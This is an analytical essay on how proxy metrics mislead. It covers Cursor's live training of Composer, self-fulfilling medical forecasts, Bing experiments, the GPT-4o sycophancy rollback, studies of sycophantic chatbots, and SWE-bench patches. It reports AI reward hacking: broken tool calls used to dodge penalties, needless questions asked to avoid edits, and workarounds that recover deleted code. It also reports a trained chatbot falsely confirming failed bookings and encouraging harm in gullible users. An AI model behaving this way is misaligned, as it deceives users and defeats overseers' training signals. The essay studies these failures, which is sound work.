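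Jackson and colleagues report that in Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. They give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. They also describe two ways the training went wrong.

### Broken tool calls

Cursor's model Composer acts through tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format for tasks such as reading a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because an invalid call never earned a negative reward.

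Ordinary training arithmetic can produce this behavior without any plan, though Cursor writes that Composer did it "deliberately". A discarded example changes nothing, so it works like a score of 0. Suppose real attempts at a hard task score −0.6 on average, and Composer makes a broken call 1% of the time. The average score is then −0.594. Under the simplified rule from Shang and colleagues, the logit of the broken call rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.594, or about 0.006. Once half of all responses are broken calls, the rate is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, about 25 times as fast. On easy tasks, where real attempts score above zero, the same rule makes broken calls rarer.

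Developers often have a sensible reason to discard examples. Most training setups cap the length of an answer, and *DAPO* (2025) explains that penalizing answers for hitting the cap can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Excluding the cut-off answers avoids this, but then the model gets no penalty for an overlong answer. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that in experiments with coding models, answers grew toward the limit faster when researchers excluded more of the cut-off ones, although excluding 30% of them produced about the same growth as excluding all. Final performance was better when researchers excluded only the cut-off answers that met further conditions, such as not repeating themselves, than when they excluded all or none.

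Other results on discarding overlong answers are mixed. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, also found that models tended to write longer answers when training left out those that hit a cap, in this case 20,000 tokens. But it found that the practice can make answers to short and medium-length problems clearer and more accurate. In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), so many good answers hit its length cap that discarding them removed most of the data. The model stopped improving, and the loss, the number engineers watch during training, did not show why. Cursor saw no benefit from the practice in small tests and decided against it, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

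Cursor fixed the problem by including the broken tool calls in the training data as negative examples. It could do this because it still had a record of the calls, even though they had been missing from the training data. Jackson and colleagues don't say how anyone noticed the problem.

The fix may be weaker for long tasks. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one failed call among hundreds has minimal effect on the final reward. For that model, Cursor added training that targets the step where the mistake occurred.

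### Questions instead of edits

In the other, subtler failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing. Jackson and colleagues write that without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. They caught the problem "through monitoring" and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate, though they don't explain the change.

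Such a trend can build up quickly when cycles are short. If the editing rate fell by 1% per cycle, it would be down by about 29% after a week of five-hour cycles. Short cycles also let Cursor release a correction quickly.

The log records how many edits the model makes, so the team could see that number fall. But it can't show whether an edit the model never made would have been good, and leaving those edits out can distort a success rate. Suppose a model edits code in response to 100 requests, and 76 edits persist on the 80 easy requests and 8 on the 20 hard ones. The success rate is 84%. If the model asks a question on all the hard requests instead, 76 of 80 edits persist, or 95%, although users have lost eight useful edits. Cursor's persistence figure could have this weakness if the company divides by the number of edits, but Jackson and colleagues don't say what it divides by.

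### Do live users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training raises the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

The argument is that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". That is true by definition, but in both failures the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Users probably disliked the broken calls, but Cursor discarded those examples before training. Users who wanted code and got a needless question may have been annoyed too, but the reward still favored the question. Cursor caught that problem because somebody was watching the editing rate.

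Later evidence from Cursor also weakens the contrast between live use and simulation, because Cursor found workarounds in simulated tasks without any live users to complain. In one kind of simulated task for Composer 2.5, an AI agent deleted a feature from a program and the model had to rebuild it. The model once recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI-based monitoring tools.

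Unlike a simulation, live users react to problems nobody thought to test for. This helps most when they notice the problem quickly. Cursor says most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. Feedback that early can catch a pointless question but will often miss a bug that appears a month later.

Tests before release can cover part of the gap. CursorBench, Cursor's main internal test, uses tasks from its engineers' own coding sessions, with a median of 181 changed lines, so a model that stopped editing would do badly on it. But a model that asked too many questions could do well on Cursor's "eager editing" test, which checks that the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question.

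### A forecast that helps make itself true

A model that only makes forecasts can affect its own record too, because people act on what it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to spare more dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

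Suppose there are 100 high-risk patients and 100 low-risk patients. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 of the high-risk patients and 80 of the low-risk patients survive. When doctors withhold it from the high-risk patients, only 20 of them survive, so 20 more people die.

The center uses AUC (also called AUROC) to check how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died. AUC is the share of correct rankings when every survivor is paired with every patient who died, with each tie counted as half.

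| Pairs of one survivor and one patient who died | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor had the better forecast | 4,800 | 6,400 |
| Both had the same forecast | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Patient who died had the better forecast | 800 | 400 |
| All pairs | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The model looks better because the doctors widened the gap between the two groups by withholding a treatment that worked.

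The record shows total deaths rising from 80 to 100, which a hospital that tracks survival could notice. But it no longer shows how high-risk patients do with radiotherapy, since none of them now receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a forecast can hinder learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If a patient dies after doctors stop treatment, the death looks the same whether or not treatment would have saved him.

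Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this effect on AUC doesn't depend on the model's initial accuracy. In their setting, if everyone used to get a treatment that never hurts, restricting it to patients with good forecasts cannot lower AUC. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised AUC by more than 0.1.

The proofs and simulations don't show how often this happens in hospitals, but doctors do use forecasts this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

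### What a change in AUC can mean

A model's AUC can fall because doctors use its predictions to save patients. Suppose nobody in the two groups received a certain treatment at first, and doctors now give it to the high-risk patients. If the number of survivors in the high-risk group rises from 40 to 60, AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.62. If 80 survive, as in the low-risk group, it falls to 0.5, the same as guessing. A hospital that judged the model by AUC might then withdraw it.

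van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a rise or fall means in each situation:

| Who got treatment before | Who gets it now | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with poor forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients with poor forecasts | Harm | Benefit |

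In every row, treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so the change in AUC shows whether that group did better or worse. This assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that nothing else affects their survival. It also requires that doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced, which is rarely the case. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking in retrospect whether a model that was never properly evaluated did harm.

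### Retraining on the results

Checking calibration would catch the problem at the cancer center. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. In the example, only 20% do. Researchers check calibration much less often than AUC, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues. A hospital that finds the discrepancy may also just retrain the model on recent patients. The new model forecasts 20% survival for the high-risk group, which is correct as long as doctors keep withholding treatment, and the lower forecast gives them even more reason to do so.

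*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After the model is retrained on such deaths, it predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. If ECMO improves enough in the meantime to save these patients, the hospital won't find out.

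*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. It also suggests that large datasets might include patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. The second suggestion helps only if such patients exist, and even then doctors may have chosen to treat those who looked most likely to recover.

### Performative prediction

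Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the general theory of forecasts like these. Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In this theory, each model θ has its own distribution of data, D(θ), which is what people would observe if they used that model. Its performative risk is its average loss on those data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

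A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using the first. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that its own use would produce. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to replace them.

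The cancer center's retrained model is stable in this sense. Suppose doctors treat high-risk patients only if the model forecasts a survival rate of at least 50%. If it forecasts 40%, the patients go untreated and 20% survive. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 20%, where it stays because the patients still go untreated.

Now suppose the cutoff is 30%. Two different forecasts would then come true. If the model predicts 40% survival, patients get treatment and 40% survive. If it predicts 20%, they go untreated and 20% survive. The second forecast has the lower squared error, 0.16 compared with 0.24, because individual outcomes are easier to predict when 80% of patients die than when 60% do. So if squared error is the loss, the performatively optimal model predicts 20% and leads to 20 more deaths per 100 patients.

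Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering risk "steering", which means moving the data toward something easier to predict. They call fitting the current data better "learning". The theory also allows other goals, so a hospital could choose a loss that counts deaths instead of forecasting errors.

Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee that retraining settles on a single stable model requires that

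ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, β how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves. A treatment cutoff can violate this condition, because a tiny change in a forecast can decide whether a patient gets treated.

Balcarcel and colleagues' other example is a model that warns of septic shock. Suppose 40 of 100 patients develop shock without early treatment and 10 do with it, and doctors treat anyone with a forecast risk of at least 20%. The model forecasts 40%, so doctors treat the patients, and 10 develop shock. After retraining on those results, it forecasts 10% for the next 100 patients, so doctors don't treat them, and 40 develop shock. If this cycle continues, the forecast is wrong every time, and doctors alternate between treating one group and leaving the next untreated.

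*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner can always find accurate forecasts in such situations if it can randomize. For instance, the shock model could forecast a risk just above 20% for a random two-thirds of the patients and just below 20% for the rest. Twenty of the 100 would then develop shock, as predicted. But an inaccurate forecast of 40% for every patient would lead to only 10 cases. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can meet a demanding standard of calibration without explaining any of the variation in outcomes.

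### When stable accuracy is good news

If nobody acts on a forecast in a way that affects the outcome, stable accuracy after deployment is good news because it means the model still works. A hospital that uses predicted lengths of stay only to plan bed space is close to this case.

Stable accuracy can also be a good sign when doctors use a model to stop a treatment that doesn't work. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if treatment doesn't change or the changes don't affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions. That conclusion seems too strong if the purpose is to spare patients side effects. If radiotherapy didn't help patients with fast-growing tumors, the cancer center would want to see the same survival without it.

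If a model is supposed to help prevent the outcome it predicts, stable accuracy is a bad sign. When 40 of the 100 patients with a 40% forecast still develop shock, either doctors are ignoring the warnings or the treatment isn't helping. If the model now overestimates the risk, the treatment may be working, but the patients may also be different, or the model may never have been good. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest checking how often staff follow the model's recommendations. If staff usually follow them, a drop in accuracy is more likely to mean that the treatment is working.

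If the hospital has retrained the model since deployment, good accuracy is weak evidence that the model helps patients. The retrained cancer model is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.80, but it helps keep patients from getting a treatment that works.

To find out whether a model helps, the hospital must compare patients' outcomes with and without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the original theory of performative prediction doesn't cover this comparison, because it assumes that a model is always in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance. They recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues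 agree that this is the best test, but warn that it can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

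## User ratings and engagement as measures of benefit

Hospitals may wait years to learn whether a model helps patients, but a company that runs a search engine or a chatbot gets clicks, ratings and return visits within hours. These signals cost almost nothing to collect, but people can click, approve and come back without being better off.

### A bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search among their top long-term goals. If the team had judged the test by queries and revenue, it would have kept the bug.

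Users who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads were now more relevant compared with the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

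Sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often, became a key part of how Bing evaluates experiments. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Experimenters can't use the number of users to compare versions in an A/B test, because they decide how many users are in each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it can rise when people are struggling and fall when they give up. The Bing team now wants revenue to rise only if measures like sessions per user don't get worse.

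Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug raises the number of queries per session to 2.4, but the user has only 9.5 sessions. Total queries rise by 14% to 22.8, while sessions per user fall by 5%.

Kohavi and colleagues don't report what happened to sessions per user in the test with the bug. Their choice of this metric assumes that people return to a search engine that serves them well and gradually stop using one that doesn't. This is reasonable for search, since people can usually tell when a page of results is useless and can easily try another search engine.

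### What users' signals record

A click shows that a link looked worth opening. A return visit may mean that the last visit went well, but it may also come from habit or an unsolved problem. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer enough to say so, usually soon after reading it. None of these signals shows whether a claim the user couldn't check was true, or whether advice that sounded good caused trouble a month later.

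Even a count of clicks can mislead, because it can rise without anyone clicking more. In another test that Kohavi and colleagues describe, a team added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. This slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. Websites fail to record some clicks because the browser moves to the next page before it sends the record, and a short delay gives the record more time to arrive.

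Ratings have the further problem that most people never give one. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, says he has long wondered who regularly clicks the thumbs-up button. People click thumbs-down out of frustration, but it is less obvious what moves a satisfied user to rate an answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, and users click at these rates:

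| What users think of the answer | Answers | Ratings for version 1 | Ratings for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90,000 | 900 thumbs-up | 1,800 thumbs-up |
| Bad | 10,000 | 600 thumbs-down | 600 thumbs-down |
| Thumbs-up share of ratings | | 60% | 75% |

Version 2 gives the same answers as version 1 but adds a compliment, which makes satisfied users twice as likely to click thumbs-up. The thumbs-up share of ratings rises by 15 percentage points, although users are satisfied with 90% of answers from both versions. More than 97% of answers from either version have no rating.

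The company could correct this selection bias by surveying a random sample of users and getting most of them to reply. But if 5,000 of the "good" answers contain a mistake that users can't spot, users will rate those answers as good in the survey too.

Who does the rating may also matter. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the 2022 reward model experiments. Schulman thinks sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A paid rater who reads a user's account of a quarrel has less reason than the user to prefer the answer that takes the user's side.

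### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, is OpenAI's account of what happened.

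OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

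Two changes that look harmless separately can together make a reward favor flattery. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change makes ratings 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. Suppose another change gives 20% of the total to a second signal that scores the two answers just as user ratings do. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher. With both, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68, so a team that tested one change at a time would approve both.

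Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

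OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for getting thumbs-ups, so a good test result was evidence that the training had worked, but not that the answers were better for the people who liked them.

OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, this testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite these impressions because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it now says was wrong.

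The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's messages. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. Its review said one of the biggest lessons was that people increasingly used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had seen much less of this a year earlier and hadn't made it a primary focus. An overly agreeable tone can do much more harm when someone asks whether to stop taking medication than when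 they want a recipe.

### The version called "HH"

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, a decision that was controversial inside the company. The reporters write that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

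Other details come from employees the article doesn't name. Four of them said that one candidate for the April update, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH had felt off to the team. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

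According to the article, that discussion took place before the launch. If so, some employees had already identified the problem by name, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the formal test results never included the discussion.

Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, and calls the episode a training and evaluation error. He writes that the people who train models' behavior at AI companies have more immediate concerns than keeping users coming back. But a training team that ignores return rates can still end up optimizing for them if it produces several versions of a model and someone else picks the one users return to most. This works like best-of-n sampling, but with whole models instead of answers.

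Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but that the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Some of those signs were in the conversations, so OpenAI could have counted them as possible harm from its chatbot without collecting a new kind of data.

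One of the first warnings came by email. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders heard from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. These people were delighted with ChatGPT and would probably have given it excellent ratings.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot contributes to a crisis, or which of these people would have become ill anyway. HH was also in use for only a few days, so it can't explain a problem that lasted through the spring and summer. Its replacement, GG, dated from late March, and the reporters count it among the updates that Altman called "too sycophant-y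 and annoying". They write that OpenAI didn't return to an earlier version because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

### What OpenAI has measured since

After releasing a less validating model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations for signs of distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. Such an estimate can include users who never complained, but signs in a conversation aren't a diagnosis and don't show whether the chatbot made anyone worse.

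These percentages also help explain why an A/B test could miss the problem. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version and half of them return the next day. At 0.07%, about 70 people would show signs of psychosis or mania. If none of them came back, the return rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 0.3 points. If the new version instead drew them into longer and more frequent conversations, the return rate would go up.

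On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that, by the company's own measurement, responses falling short of its standards for users in distress became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI used language models to grade the safety tests published alongside that figure, which compare the August and October versions of the model.

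Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University also found in tests that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the *Times* that GPT-5 couldn't pick up harmful patterns that develop over a long conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

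In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that treats heavy use as a sign of benefit would count some of its worst-off users among those it helped most.

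### How people rate answers that take their side

OpenAI hasn't published ratings for HH, but researchers have run experiments on whether people prefer sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 language models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

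They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved. The table shows how answers differed in the group whose chatbot endorsed their actions.

| Participants' answers after the chat | Difference from the disapproving chatbot |
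|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −10% |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% |

A company that collected only ratings and return visits would see only the last two rows and release the sycophantic version. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single response. Sycophantic responses increased people's belief that they were right by more in these experiments, 62% and 43%, and reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that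 the response came from a human.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition. According to a 2025 preprint of the same title, one chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. Nobody had established who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some of them may have had good reason not to apologize. The live experiment shows that people prefer a chatbot that tells them they were right to one that tells them they were wrong, but not how they would rate a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" responses as approval, which makes such a comparison difficult to set up. The study measured people's intentions after one conversation, not whether they later apologized or returned to the chatbot.

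Still, the results suggest why return visits could be a good measure of quality for Bing but a misleading one for OpenAI. Bing's users could see when a page of results was bad. Participants in these experiments, however, often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and they mentioned objectivity about as often whichever chatbot they had used, according to the preprint. If people can't tell that a chatbot's advice is one-sided, they won't stop using it for that reason.

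### Training on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when it is trained on such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. Their training method works with single answers marked good or bad, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that companies collect from users.

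In one of four settings, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of booking. The researchers then used an AI judge to remove conversations with harmful behavior from the training data. This could stop the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

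In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that these users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged the harmful behavior. The trained model encouraged the behavior in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice, because it could distinguish the two groups by the background information in their conversations.

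Even a small group of users can make harmful behavior raise a model's approval rating. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, while one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets 2%. A model that can recognize the 20 users can reach 100% by encouraging them and giving everyone else sound advice, which raises the metric by two points but harms those 20 users.

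Standard tests mostly failed to reveal this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because those tests lacked the cues that triggered the behavior. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting. But it did improve the model's test scores, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

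No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. They describe one setup, in which users ask whether to try something harmful, as unrealistic. They also had an AI model write backgrounds implying that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but report that the results hold without this hint. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behavior. The study shows that training on user ratings can produce targeted harm, but it can't show how often this happens in commercial products, because nobody knows what share of real users give ratings like these.

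### Asking users what they want

One way to improve on clicks is to ask people what they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on Twitter, now X. Twitter chose posts to show by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying to a post or spending at least two minutes on one. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

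Tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the algorithm's picks 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but 0.18 lower for political tweets.

These are small differences. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated higher than one from the chronological list about 45% of the time. For tweets of all kinds, the figure would be 52%. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological list. So engagement was of some use as a guide to what people wanted, but on politics it favored tweets they tended to rate slightly lower.

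Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. They then tested a version that still ranked tweets by users' preferences but broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility toward the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side.

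The study covered one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. They also had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which the algorithm had selected. What people say they want is also a proxy for what benefits them. Some people may want to see only posts they agree with and be worse informed as a result. Surveys reach people who never click and give users time to reflect, but they still record opinions about the content rather than its later effects.

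### The case for user feedback

User feedback reveals failures that developers didn't think to test for. The ChatGPT update HH had passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, but its most vocal users spotted the problem almost immediately. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw the update. User feedback had also supported the launch, but it came as totals from an A/B test, without the explanations of what was wrong that users gave when they complained.

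Experts are also poor at predicting what users will like. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they targeted. If the company had relied on its designers' judgment instead of A/B tests, it would have released many changes that did nothing or made things worse. So it isn't obvious that OpenAI should have trusted a few testers who thought a model felt off. They were right about HH, but nobody has published a count of how often such testers are wrong.

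Overriding users has drawbacks too. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. By mid-October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues. Customers can now choose a friendlier personality. That month, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley told the staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

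Some of the users who missed GPT-4o may have been unhealthily dependent on it, while others may just have found it more pleasant or useful. Return rates don't show which users were in which group. Lambert raises the possibility that even HH was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, withdrawing it protected some people but left many others with a worse assistant. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, makes the related point that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Offering a choice of personalities helps, but the people most likely to choose a chatbot that agrees with them may include those it would harm.

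Users' reactions are more reliable when users can tell whether an answer was good. Someone whose code won't run knows it within a minute, so her thumbs-down is good evidence of a failure. But a user who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother may never find out that the answer was bad, and he is more likely to click thumbs-up if it takes his side.

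## Tests and AI judges as measures of correct work

A programmer can catch errors in her code before users do by writing a test, a short program that runs the code and checks the result. Tests suit an improvement loop because they require few resources and aren't affected by a confident tone. But a test checks only the behavior its author thought of. It doesn't measure whether other people can maintain the code or whether anybody wanted it.

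### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks built from real issues (bug reports and requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets an issue's description and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch passes if it satisfies tests that the old code failed and doesn't break tests that the old code passed.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examines how many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests would be accepted by the projects they were written for. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches. METR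 therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On this scale, test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than approval rates, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions.

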